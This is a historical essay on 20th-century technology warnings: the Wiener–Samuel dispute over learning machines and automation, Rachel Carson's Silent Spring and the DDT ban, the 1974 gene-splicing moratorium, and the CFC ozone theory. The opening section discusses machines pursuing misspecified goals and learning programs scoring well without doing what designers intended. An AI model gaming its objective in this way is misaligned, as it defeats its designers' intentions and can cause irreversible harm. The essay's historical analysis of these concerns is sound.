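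Nobody chose the new weights, and Samuel might well have preferred move A. In this sense the program produced something he did not put in. Computer scientists liked to say that a computer does only what it is programmed to do. The mathematician I. J. Good (1962) thought this saying had "begun to wear thin" now that computers could play checkers and prove theorems. Samuel was still right that the program had no goal of its own, since he had written the rule for changing the weights and had told the program to play to win.

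But Wiener's argument works even if machines have no will. A player can win at checkers by capturing every opposing piece or by leaving the opponent no legal move. Suppose a careless programmer tells the machine to capture as many pieces as possible. It may pass up a move that would win at once by blocking the opponent, because it can capture more pieces by playing on. The machine would then be following its instructions exactly, as Samuel said it would, without doing what the programmer wanted.

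A checkers program is a poor example of the danger, though, because the programmer can see it play badly, correct the instruction and start another game. Wiener's warning matters most where a mistake can't be corrected, and in 1960 he could not point to a learning machine used in that way. He also invited misunderstanding by comparing machines to clever slaves who dominated their masters, and by citing Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist who had predicted that machines would take over. Arthur Samuel's reply is a good answer to those passages, but it doesn't address Wiener's example of the bottle factory.

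Samuel allowed one possible exception. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long article in *Fortune*, reported Samuel's view that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of people. Samuel thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. The article also gave an estimate that the parts would cost over $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. That total is wrong, since the article's own figures of 10 billion cells with at most 10,000 connections each give at most about $1 trillion, a millionth as much.

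Samuel never changed his mind about Wiener. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and called the fears largely unjustified. Many AI researchers have since sided with Wiener on the narrower point, because learning programs have often found ways to score well without doing what their designers intended. People warning about AI have often quoted his sentence about purpose.

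### What newspapers and magazines made of it

Newspapers covered the dispute as a question of whether machines would take over. Freethink reproduces two of the headlines, "Machines That Think Held Evil", about Wiener, and "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World", about the reply. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) quotes a comic poem from 1961 in which scientists fear that the machines will "make mincemeat of Wieners". A machine takeover made a better story than Wiener's example of a bottle factory programmed with the wrong goal, and it was easier to dismiss.

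Magazines gave more space to jobs. The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950) contrasted the scientists' fears with the confidence of the engineers building the machines, who expected them to create hundreds of thousands of jobs. Rough Type's *The machines are taking over* describes a long 1961 *Life* feature of the same name, which warned that computers would make middle managers obsolete.

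Wiener gave both warnings to a large audience in February 1964, the month before he died, in a *U.S. News & World Report* interview titled "Machines Smarter Than Men?" When the interviewer asked about robots taking over the earth, Wiener called that science fiction unless people left everything to the machine. He said that a computer with the wrong definition of victory could "win the war technically and destroy everything." He also said that computers would take many more jobs, and that society could no longer value people by the work they did.

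### The Triple Revolution

Four days after Wiener's death, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. The three revolutions were in automation, weapons and civil rights, but most of the text was about automation. The committee claimed that computers and self-regulating machines could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. It argued that jobs would therefore no longer work as a way to distribute income, and called on the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

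*The New York Times* reported the memorandum on its front page. Within about a year, more than 500 newspapers and magazines had covered it, according to Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed*. The 34 signers were well known and included Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the publisher of *Scientific American*, but hardly any of them built computers or ran factories.

The signers had some evidence. By Hong's figures, manufacturers used seven general-purpose computers in 1951 and about 7,500 ten years later. The next year one signer, the writer Michael Harrington, reported in *Statues of Daedalus* (1965) that output per hour of work had grown by 2 percent a year from 1909 to 1947 but by 3.6 percent a year from 1960 to 1963. By then, ten men could make as many engine blocks as 400 had made in 1954.

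Such productivity growth does not necessarily raise unemployment. If workers produce 3.6 percent more per hour and customers buy 3.6 percent more, employers need as many hours of work as before. Economists therefore argued about demand. "Expansionists" thought unemployment was high because people and businesses were spending too little, and that tax cuts or public spending would reduce it. "Structuralists" thought automation was the main cause, so extra spending would not be enough.

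Critics also doubted that automation was spreading so fast. An essay in The New York Review of Books cited a Labor Department study of the country's 36 largest industries. Only 14 were likely to use computers to control production in the next decade, and eight of those, such as oil refining, were already highly mechanised.

### The commission and the job market

Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964. John F. Kennedy had announced plans for a commission on automation in 1963, during a railway labour dispute, and Johnson had asked Congress to create one two weeks before the memorandum appeared, so the memorandum did not prompt the proposal. The commission's members included Reuther, IBM's chairman Thomas Watson Jr., and the economist Robert Solow.

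The commission reported in February 1966 that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". Productivity was growing faster than before the war, but not fast enough to make mass unemployment inevitable, and unemployment had been high mainly because demand had grown too slowly. The commission accepted that automation could ruin particular workers and towns. It recommended public jobs for people who could not find work, more free education, and a minimum income for every family. It rejected the memorandum's diagnosis but endorsed a milder version of its remedy. Reuther and two other union leaders on the commission complained that the report lacked urgency.

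Events soon supported the expansionists. Congress cut taxes in 1964, and spending on the Vietnam War then added to demand. Unemployment fell from 5.7 percent in 1963 to 3.8 percent in 1966 and 3.5 percent in 1969, while nonfarm employment rose by about 12 million in the five years from 1964. Wiener's deadline of ten to twenty years ran out in 1969, when unemployment was at its lowest since 1953. His two-year forecast had also failed, as unemployment fell to about 3 percent after the Korean War began in 1950.

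Samuel's 1981 comments explain part of the error. Like most people in the early 1950s, Wiener underestimated how hard it would be to connect a computer to the physical world, and especially to give it the vision that even menial factory work requires. The LessWrong post adds that he paid too little attention to economics, since people who save money on cheaper goods spend it on something else. It also reports that more than a million factory workers lost their jobs to the first wave of automation, even though total employment grew. Several commenters defend Wiener because he was describing machines that could do any work an average person could do, and such machines did not arrive in the 1960s. This defense supports his reasoning, but he was still wrong about the timing.

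The failed forecast had a lasting effect on professional opinion. Rough Type's *Technological unemployment, then and now* quotes the economist Lawrence Summers recalling that in the 1970s, "smart people" such as Solow dismissed technological unemployment and "stupid people" worried about it.

### Why only one warning drew an inquiry

Officials probably investigated jobs and ignored machine purposes because unemployment was already a problem they could study. The government published the rate every month, and it averaged more than 5 percent in every year from 1958 to 1964. Unions, employers and members of Congress all wanted something done, and a commission could weigh familiar remedies such as tax cuts, retraining and public works. The soundness of the two warnings cannot explain the choice, since the jobs forecast failed and Wiener's argument about purposes survived Samuel's reply.

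Wiener also warned about machines given badly chosen purposes, but these had not yet harmed anyone, and no government department was responsible for the problem. His evidence was a checkers program, some fairy tales and a few imagined disasters. He ended the *Science* article by urging people to imagine where new techniques might lead, which gave legislators no specific proposal to vote on. The most urgent cases were in military command systems, where secrecy kept outsiders from checking whether he was right. The expert who knew the checkers program best had also told the public not to worry. When two other researchers raised similar concerns in *Science*, Burck objected that their warnings came "not from experience, but from supposition and extrapolation", and told *Fortune*'s readers that military and computer experts were already studying the problem of speed.

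## Silent Spring in The New Yorker, 1962–1972

*The New Yorker* ran Rachel Carson's articles on chemical pesticides in June 1962. She could point to dead robins, dead salmon and measurements of DDT in human fat, whereas Norbert Wiener could not name anyone whom a learning machine had hurt. Carson was a biologist who had worked at the US Fish and Wildlife Service for sixteen years, and her books about the sea had made her the most popular nature writer in the country.

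Armies used DDT, a cheap synthetic insecticide, to protect troops from typhus and malaria during the Second World War, and farmers took it up after 1945. A few scientists objected at once. *Rhetoric and Response* (Mart, 2010) reports that *Harper's*, *Time* and *The New Yorker* printed critical articles in 1945, but that these received little attention amid the enthusiasm for the new chemical. *Reader's Digest* turned down an article Carson offered about DDT tests near her home in Maryland.

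Complaints grew after 1957, when the Department of Agriculture began spraying huge areas from the air to eradicate the gypsy moth and the fire ant. Birds and fish died, and a group of Long Island residents sued to stop the spraying. In 1958 a friend wrote to Carson about birds that DDT had killed on Cape Cod. She tried again to interest a magazine and failed, according to NRDC's *The Story of Silent Spring*. William Shawn, the editor of *The New Yorker*, then indicated that he would probably publish her findings if she expanded them into a book-length series, according to the Library of America (2018). She wrote most of it during treatment for breast cancer.

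### Carson's evidence

Carson's case began with the persistence of DDT, which belongs to a family of chemicals called chlorinated hydrocarbons. These break down so slowly that their half-life in soil is measured in years. They dissolve in fat, so animals store them. Wind, water and migrating animals carry them far from the treated fields. *Use of Pesticides* (1963), a review that the President's Science Advisory Committee wrote for John F. Kennedy, reported DDT in fish far out at sea and an average of 12 parts per million in the body fat of Americans who did not work with the chemical.

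A persistent chemical can reach a harmful dose in animals even when the water contains very little of it. At Clear Lake in California, officials had used TDE, a close relative of DDT, against gnats. The water contained 0.02 parts per million and the plankton 5, or 250 times as much. Fish eat a great deal of plankton and keep most of the chemical, and their fat contained hundreds to thousands of parts per million. TDE killed the grebes that ate the fish, although the concentration in their fat was somewhat lower than in the fishes' fat.

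Robins also died in Wisconsin and Michigan, where towns sprayed elms with DDT to stop Dutch elm disease. Earthworms ate the fallen leaves and survived with the poison inside them, and then robins ate the worms. Bird deaths approached 80 percent in some heavily treated areas. In New Brunswick, spraying forests with half a pound of DDT per acre nearly wiped out the year's young salmon in the Miramichi River in 1954 and again in 1956. Some of these losses followed careless spraying, but others followed programmes that had gone exactly as planned, and better training would not have prevented those.

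Carson also argued that pesticide use was self-defeating. A spray leaves alive the few insects that tolerate it. They breed, and farmers need a heavier dose or a new chemical to kill their descendants. The science advisers counted more than 100 pests that had become resistant to at least one pesticide. In a speech in January 1963, Carson said that insects had destroyed 10 percent of crops before DDT and 25 percent since. That comparison is weak, because farmers had also changed what they grew and how they grew it.

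Her evidence on human cancer was much weaker. Carson thought that small doses over a lifetime could cause cancer and genetic damage. She relied on animal experiments, reasoning about cells, and the histories of individual patients, which her critics called unverifiable, according to American Heritage's *Rachel Carson and Silent Spring* (2026). The experiments the advisers reviewed had mixed results. Mice that ate dieldrin or aldrin, two related insecticides, at 10 parts per million developed four times as many liver tumours. Rats on 5 parts per million of DDT had changes in their livers but no tumours. A few volunteers had swallowed up to 35 milligrams of DDT a day with no apparent ill effects over 18 months, but a trial that small and short could not have detected a cancer that takes decades to appear.

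Nobody in 1962 could have settled whether DDT causes cancer in people. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans, based on sufficient evidence from animals and limited evidence from people.

### Preparing for attack

Carson expected the chemical industry to attack her. The book had 55 pages of notes and a list of experts who had read the manuscript. Her agent, Marie Rodell, sent advance proofs to scientists and prominent citizens so that respectable people would have read it before anyone could call Carson a crackpot. Lawyers for her publisher, Houghton Mifflin, reviewed the text line by line, and *The New Yorker* did its own detailed review. Carson also insisted that the publisher buy libel insurance and that her contract limit her personal liability.

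Carson's choice of sources also helped. A Massachusetts newspaper noted approvingly that she drew on medical journals and Department of Agriculture bulletins and quoted no organic gardeners, whom most Americans then regarded as cranks.

Even so, the book left out the benefits of pesticides, which Stoll (2012), in *Rachel Carson's Silent Spring, a Book that Changed the World*, considers the most telling criticism of it. Carson's defenders answered that the industry had already advertised those benefits. Shawn had told her she did not have to be impartial about everything, since "one doesn't condone murder".

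### The summer of 1962

*The New Yorker*, which had given a whole issue to John Hersey's "Hiroshima" in 1946, ran Carson's work in three parts on 16, 23 and 30 June 1962. *Silent Spring—I* (Carson, 1962) opened with a fable about a pretty farming town that falls under a blight and loses its birdsong. *Silent Spring—II* (Carson, 1962) described the killing of wildlife, and *Silent Spring—III* (Carson, 1962) began with what happens inside living cells. Carson compared pesticides to radioactive fallout, which her readers already feared as an invisible poison in food.

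The serial contained about a third of the book, according to *Section VII*, part of an online ethics case study. It left out many of the book's sources and cautions. Scholars disagree about how these cuts changed the argument. Priscilla Coit Murphy thinks magazine readers could have taken the serial as a call to ban every pesticide. Gary Kroll finds it more conservative than the book because it stressed the danger to people over the balance of nature, though his description fits the third instalment better than the second. Carson said many times that she did not want to end all pesticide use, and most newspapers believed her, but she did object to any use of the long-lasting chlorinated hydrocarbons.

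Mart reports that by mid-August newspapers had already run many editorials, columns and letters about the articles, four members of Congress had read extracts into the record, and Carson had received more than 400 admiring letters. *'Silent Spring' is Now Noisy Summer* (Lee, 1962), published in *The New York Times* on 22 July, described an industry "highly irritated by a quiet woman author" (quoted in Bill Moyers Journal's *Rachel Carson*).

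In mid-July Americans also learned that thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe and Canada had prescribed for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had kept it off the American market. At his news conference on 1 August, President Kennedy praised her and called for stronger protection against harmful drugs (Kennedy, 1962). Stoll argues that few events could have illustrated Carson's message so well, since well-meaning experts had misused a powerful chemical and one woman had blocked its sale in the United States.

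Thalidomide probably made Carson's warning easier to believe, although no one measured the effect. But it was not evidence about pesticides. Pregnant women had taken thalidomide in full doses, and the deformities were so unusual that doctors could eventually trace them to the drug. If traces of DDT were causing some cancers, those patients would look like any other cancer patients. The difference also shows in how fast the law changed. Congress was already considering a drug bill and passed a strict one in October 1962, while DDT stayed on the market for another ten years.

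On 29 August a reporter told Kennedy that scientists were increasingly worried about the long-range effects of DDT and other pesticides, and asked whether he had considered having the Department of Agriculture or the Public Health Service look into it more closely. Kennedy replied that they already were, "particularly, of course, since Miss Carson's book" (*The President's News Conference*, 1962). The book would not be in shops for another month. The excerpts in *The New Yorker* had caused the stir in Washington, and according to Stoll they led Kennedy to ask his science advisers to investigate.

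Houghton Mifflin published *Silent Spring* on 27 September, with 40,000 copies already sold. It was the Book-of-the-Month Club's choice for October, and Carson told a friend that the club would take it to "farms and hamlets" where people had never seen a bookstore, "much less the New Yorker". The articles had reached editors and officials, but the book sold hundreds of thousands of copies and reached a much wider public. Murphy's *What a Book Can Do* (2007) is about this kind of difference.

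### The industry's reply

Chemical companies began opposing *Silent Spring* before the book came out. Velsicol, which made the insecticides chlordane and heptachlor, wrote to Houghton Mifflin suggesting that it halt publication. According to Encyclopedia.com's introduction to Lee's article, Velsicol also warned *Audubon* magazine that printing extracts might endanger its employees' livelihoods, and another company threatened to sue *The New Yorker* if it ran the final instalment. The editor answered that "everything in those articles has been checked and is true" and invited the company to sue, but nobody did.

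The National Agricultural Chemicals Association paid for advertisements, pamphlets and press conferences. Stoll puts the cost at $25,000, while the Encyclopedia.com introduction and American Heritage put it at about $250,000. Monsanto distributed 5,000 copies of "The Desolate Year", a parody in which insects and famine overrun a country without pesticides. Companies sent doctors information kits to help them calm worried patients, and threatened to pull advertising from publications that reviewed the book favourably.

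Many attacks on Carson were personal. *Time* called her argument "hysterically overemphatic". Ezra Taft Benson, a former secretary of agriculture, wrote to Dwight Eisenhower that she was "probably a communist" and wondered why a spinster cared so much about genetics. Other critics pointed out that she had no doctorate or university post.

At least one reply addressed Carson's evidence. Robert White-Stevens, a chemist at American Cyanamid, cited the Audubon Society's annual Christmas bird count, in which the number of robins recorded had risen by nearly 1,200 percent over two decades. But far more volunteers were counting by then, and counting in more places turns up more robins. Scientists quickly rebutted the argument once it appeared in a journal, though farm newsletters and newspaper columns had already spread it widely.

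*Section VII* concludes that the attacks gave the book even more publicity. This is plausible, because the *Times* article about the industry's anger ran three weeks after the last instalment, when a magazine series would normally have dropped out of the news. But Carson's three previous books had been bestsellers, so this one would have sold well anyway. According to *Distillations*, Robert Roland, who later ran the chemical manufacturers' association, thought the industry had made a mistake by not engaging with her properly.

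On 3 April 1963, *CBS Reports* broadcast an hour-long program on the dispute over *Silent Spring*. Carson, by then seriously ill, was calm and reasonable. White-Stevens appeared in a white laboratory coat and warned that following her teachings would return humanity to the Dark Ages. The next day, Senator Abraham Ribicoff announced hearings on pollution, including pesticides.

### What the science advisers endorsed

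Kennedy released his advisers' report on 15 May 1963. Carson and the press treated it as a vindication, and the Natural Resources Defense Council still says it "thoroughly vindicated" her. The advisers agreed with much of what she had written but did not go through her claims one by one. They mentioned her only once, to say that people had been generally unaware of the toxicity of pesticides until *Silent Spring*.

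The President's Science Advisory Committee agreed with Carson about how pesticides persist, move through the food chain and kill wildlife. It also sharply criticized regulation, finding that officials had good evidence that pesticides worked but much poorer evidence that they were safe. When there were no data on people, the FDA was supposed to set the legal limit for residues on food at a hundredth of the lowest dose that affected the most sensitive test animal. But it had set limits for dieldrin, aldrin, heptachlor and chlordane even though no experiment had found a dose without effects. If the Department of Agriculture refused to register a product, the company could demand registration "under protest" and sell it anyway, with nothing on the label to tell the buyer. Congress ended this practice in 1964.

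In their boldest recommendation, the advisers wrote that "elimination of the use of persistent toxic pesticides should be the goal." They proposed an "orderly reduction", starting with federal programmes, and exempted the control of insects that spread disease.

*Use of Pesticides*, the 1963 report by a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee, did not recommend an immediate ban on DDT or any other pesticide. It began with several pages on the benefits that Carson had left out, and the panel wrote that farmers and health officials had to keep using pesticides. Residues were low and rarely above the legal limits, at least in food sold across state lines. The panel judged DDT's toxicity to people to be low. It thought that concentration up the food chain mattered less for humans, because they mostly eat plants or animals that eat plants, and the government could regulate livestock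 feed. The panel did not conclude that pesticides were causing cancer in people, and asked for better studies. The report supported Carson's claims about wildlife and careless regulation, but her claims about human health remained unproven.

### From the report to the ban

After 1963 the evidence about birds grew stronger. President Johnson's Task Force on Environmental Pollution (1964) concluded that pesticides had probably caused or contributed to drastic declines in eagles and ospreys. Later in the decade biologists found that a breakdown product of DDT made birds of prey lay eggs with thin shells, which broke in the nest. This was worse than poisoning individual robins, because a population that cannot hatch its eggs will disappear even if no adult is poisoned.

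The decisive pressure to restrict DDT came from repeated lawsuits by the Environmental Defense Fund, which scientists and a lawyer founded on Long Island in 1967. The Department of Agriculture had begun cancelling some uses of DDT, and in January 1971, under a court order that the group had won, the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began proceedings to cancel the rest. DDT's sellers demanded a hearing, at which 125 expert witnesses testified over seven months. The hearing examiner, Edmund Sweeney, thought the remaining uses should continue. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, overruled him on 14 June 1972 and banned nearly all of those uses from the end of the year.

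Ruckelshaus cited DDT's persistence, its spread through the environment and its concentration in food chains. *Silent Spring* had described all three in *The New Yorker* ten years earlier. He also said that less harmful substitutes were available, though some were so poisonous to handle that the government had to train farmers to use them.

Carson's articles cannot explain most of the fall in DDT use. According to EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972), American use peaked at nearly 80 million pounds in 1959, three years before the articles. By 1971, the year before the ban, it had fallen by more than four-fifths, to about 13 million pounds. EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975) attributes the decline to resistant insects, better pesticides, public concern and government restrictions. Carson could have influenced only the last two, and the Department of Agriculture had started to cut its own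 DDT spraying in 1958, before her articles appeared.

The articles deserve most credit for the inquiry of 1962 and 1963. Scientists had been warning about DDT since the mid-1940s without getting a president's attention, and Kennedy named Carson when he explained why his officials were looking into it. By the end of 1962, state legislators had introduced more than forty bills on pesticides. After that, the articles' influence is harder to separate from that of the book and other events. An oil spill at Santa Barbara and a fire on Cleveland's polluted Cuyahoga River kept the environment in the news in 1969, and the first Earth Day in 1970 put heavy pressure on politicians. The bookseller Red Emma's, summarizing the revisionist history *The Myth of Silent Spring*, points out that Americans had been protesting against pollution since the nineteenth century.

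A ban on DDT would probably have come without the articles, but later and with less public support. Opponents on Long Island were already in court in 1958, and insects were becoming resistant to DDT. Carson's wider hope, that people would rely less on chemicals to control nature, did not come true. By Mart's figures, American farms used twice as much pesticide in 1994 as in 1962.

### The malaria charge

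The most serious accusation against Carson is that she caused millions of deaths from malaria. Thomas Jukes, another chemist who had worked at American Cyanamid, made an early version of it in 1971, arguing that an American ban would turn the whole world against DDT and wreck the campaign against malaria. The accusation spread much more widely in the 2000s. A character in Michael Crichton's 2004 novel *State of Fear* claims that banning DDT killed more people than Hitler, and free-market think tanks repeated the accusation against Carson around the centenary of her birth in 2007.

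The 1972 order banning DDT exempted exports and public health uses, including malaria control. American companies exported 35 million pounds of DDT that year, half as much as in 1970, but the drop came before the ban took effect. Stoll adds that the World Health Organization reluctantly gave up on DDT because mosquitoes were becoming resistant to it, largely through its overuse on farms. Carson had warned about resistance in 1962, and using less DDT on farms would have kept it effective against mosquitoes for longer.

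Critics are right that DDT can still save lives. South Africa stopped spraying it in houses in 1996 and switched to other insecticides. Malaria rose sharply as mosquitoes resistant to the replacements spread, and fell again after the government went back to DDT in 2000. The country was free to resume spraying, and the Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on persistent pollutants, still allows member countries to use DDT against insects that carry disease, though it ended their use of it on crops. Kennedy's advisers had proposed a similar policy in 1963.

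## Gene splicing and the ozone layer: two warnings of 1974

On 28 June 1974 *Nature* published a paper by Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, who had worked out that gases from spray cans could damage the ozone layer. On 26 July *Science* published a letter in which eleven biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments. Nobody could yet point to any harm from spray-can gases or spliced genes, whereas *Silent Spring* had described birds that were already dead. Most people never saw either journal, but within two years shoppers were avoiding spray cans and a city council had halted gene-splicing research at Harvard.

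### The experiment Berg put off

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, joins pieces of DNA from different organisms. Certain enzymes cut DNA at particular sequences and leave short loose ends, which stick to any other DNA cut the same way. A biologist can use these enzymes to attach a frog gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria. A bacterium that takes up the plasmid copies the frog gene every time it divides.

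Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had found a way to join the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to other DNA. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, was alarmed when he heard about this, before Berg published it in 1972. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut. If tumour genes got into a culture of it, bacteria carrying them might infect laboratory workers. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that Berg held off because he could not be certain that his staff were safe. He also knew that many people entering the field were biochemists, who tended to treat viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned a microbiologist's precautions.

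By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen of Stanford, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and their colleagues had put a plasmid with genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it kept working. Many laboratories could now do the same. Biologists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg.

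### The letter and the Asilomar meeting

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), Berg's committee called for a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt, on two types of experiment. Scientists were not to give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new abilities to make toxins, or to link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that replicates in bacteria. The committee also wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, to write safety guidelines, and it proposed an international meeting early the next year.

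The letter's signers wrote that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that postponement would mean losing some worthwhile experiments. Cohen and Boyer, who were among those with the most to lose from a delay, both signed it. Many scientists protested, but as far as anyone knows they all complied. Time's *DOOMSDAY* found no precedent since 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

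In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. One of the journalists covered the meeting for *Rolling Stone* in an article titled "The Pandora's Box Congress". The scientists argued for days about which experiments were dangerous. Some then became keener on rules when the lawyers explained that an injured technician could sue. The scientists agreed, though not unanimously, to end the moratorium and resume most work under strict precautions.

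NIH turned their recommendations into guidelines in the summer of 1976. For each kind of experiment, the guidelines set a level of physical containment from P1 to P4. P1 was ordinary good practice. A P3 laboratory had to keep its air pressure lower than in the rooms outside, so that air leaked in, not out, and a P4 laboratory needed airlocks and showers. The guidelines also set a level of biological containment, which used the bacterium as a barrier. EK1 meant a standard strain called K-12, which does not easily settle in the human bowel. EK2 meant a version that biologists had weakened so that only about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 was an EK2 strain that had also passed feeding tests in animals.

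Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, making public policy in private. The organisers had invited almost no one but researchers. They had also limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, which worried many outsiders more. Berg and his colleagues could answer that the immediate question was technical, and that reporters had watched them discuss it. That is a fair defence of the agenda, but it doesn't explain why a laboratory's neighbours, who would share the risk of an escape, had no say in how much risk to accept.

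### Cambridge holds a hearing

Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon got a say in Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory there. A local weekly exposed the dispute among Harvard's biologists over the plan, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called a hearing for 23 June 1976. High school students opened it by singing "This Land Is Your Land", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, a record of the hearings, shows Vellucci telling the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room, including him, were laypeople who did not know the abbreviations.

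Mark Ptashne, a Harvard molecular biologist, defended the work before the council, while his colleague George Wald, a Nobel laureate, opposed it. At a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council later extended the moratorium.

Liebe Cavalieri, a biochemist at the Sloan-Kettering Institute in New York, made the case against gene splicing in *The New York Times Magazine* on 22 August. In "New Strains of Life—or Death", he argued that a single accident might endanger humanity, because nobody can call back a microbe once it has begun to spread. He was right that such an escape would be irreversible, but he had no more evidence than Berg's committee that it was likely, and he stressed the catastrophe much more than their letter had. The article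 probably helped to spread the dispute beyond Cambridge, but it could not have started it there, because the council had voted six weeks earlier.

The council also wanted a panel of citizens to study the question. Some people advised the city manager to appoint supporters, opponents and a few neutral members. He rejected this in a letter to the council (Cambridge City Manager, 1976) and chose residents who had not taken a side in the dispute. Cambridge Day counts seven members, including a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a physician, none of whom had done biology research. *The Crimson* counted eight. The panel met twice a week for four months and, like a jury, heard each side present its case.

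The board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines. It also proposed that Cambridge ban any experiment too dangerous for an EK2 strain and set up a permanent five-member committee to oversee the laboratories. The council made these proposals law in February 1977. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that the final vote was unanimous. Vellucci voted in favour but filed an affidavit recording that he still opposed the law.

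This is good evidence that people without scientific training can judge a technical warning when they have months to do it and can question experts on both sides. Few magazine readers have that much time or the chance to question experts. The board's job was also easier because it could start from guidelines that specialists had spent more than a year writing.

### Why the fear faded

In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on gene splicing. The NIH guidelines applied only to researchers with NIH funding, so drug companies could legally ignore them. Kennedy proposed a national commission with power over everyone who did gene splicing. Universities and scientific societies lobbied hard against the bills, and none passed. The National Library of Medicine writes that no local law passed either, but Cambridge did pass one.

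The lobbyists had new evidence. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, at first one of the more worried biologists, spent over a year crippling K-12 to meet the EK2 standard. He found that even the ordinary strain survives poorly outside the laboratory, and in April 1977 he wrote to the director of NIH that he no longer thought most such experiments dangerous. That June, specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that adding a foreign gene would not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. A bacterium needs many traits working together to cause an epidemic, and K-12 had lost several of them during decades in laboratories.

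NIH also tested the kind of experiment that had worried Pollack. Its researchers put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. Mice that swallowed the bacteria did not catch the virus. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected in *Nature* in 1979 that these experiments had not covered all the risks, and a test of one virus in one weakened strain clearly could not do so. But thousands of experiments followed without a known case of illness from spliced DNA, and NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages starting in 1978.

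Susan Wright, a historian of science, later argued that participants in the early meetings had reached a consensus by narrowing the question to whether K-12 could start an epidemic. They said less about the danger to laboratory workers or about other microbes. She has a point about how the consensus formed, but the safety record since then covers many other organisms and is harder to dismiss than the consensus.

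The infections described in the Berg letter would probably not have happened even without a moratorium. But the letter had said only that nobody knew whether they would, which was true in 1974, and it proposed the experiments that found out. The moratorium delayed research by about seven months, and was followed by several years of rules that proved stricter than necessary.

### How a spray can destroys ozone

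Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. In the early 1970s they were used as the propellant in cans of hairspray and deodorant and as the coolant in refrigerators. They don't burn, poison people or react with most other substances, which made them safe to use at home but also let them build up in the air. James Lovelock, a British scientist, had found traces of one CFC in the air over the Atlantic. His measurements suggested that the atmosphere held about as much of it as manufacturers had ever produced. Nothing near the ground was breaking it down, so Rowland and Molina asked where it would go.

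They worked out the answer in steps. The gas drifts upward for years until it reaches the stratosphere, above most of the ozone. There it meets ultraviolet light strong enough to break off a chlorine atom. The chlorine (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

The resulting chlorine monoxide (ClO) then meets a single oxygen atom (O), of which there are many at that height:

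ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The two reactions turn an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into ordinary oxygen and leave the chlorine atom able to react again. It can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a compound that rain eventually washes out, so a small amount of CFC can do a great deal of damage. Ozone absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation, which causes skin cancer, and each 1 percent of ozone lost lets through about 2 percent more UV-B.

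Molina and Rowland also estimated that the gases last between 40 and 150 years in the atmosphere. The best argument for acting on their calculation was that if people waited to see the damage, it would continue for decades after they stopped releasing the gases.

### Hairspray in the newspapers

Reporters mostly missed the *Nature* paper. Rowland and Molina presented their results again at a meeting of the American Chemical Society in September 1974, with a press conference, and on 26 September *The New York Times* reported the threat from aerosols on its front page. *The New Yorker* ran a long article by Paul Brodeur the following April. The chemistry was difficult, but spray cans made the story easy to tell because many readers had one at home and could stop using it immediately.

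Manufacturers replied that the theory was unproven, and at first they were right. Nobody had yet measured chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere or detected a loss of ozone. An industry group sponsored an American tour by Richard Scorer, a British professor who ridiculed the theory, and the trade magazine *Aerosol Age* raised the possibility that the Soviet secret service was behind the theory. DuPont, the largest producer, was more careful, promising in a full-page newspaper advertisement in June 1975 to stop making the compounds if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by depleting ozone.

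Shoppers began buying fewer aerosols before that evidence arrived, and S. C. Johnson, the maker of Pledge furniture polish, announced in 1975 that it would give up CFCs. By most accounts, American use of CFCs in spray cans had dropped by more than half by the time the federal ban came. A recession in 1974 and 1975 explains some of the early fall in sales, but not why companies advertised their new cans as free of CFCs.

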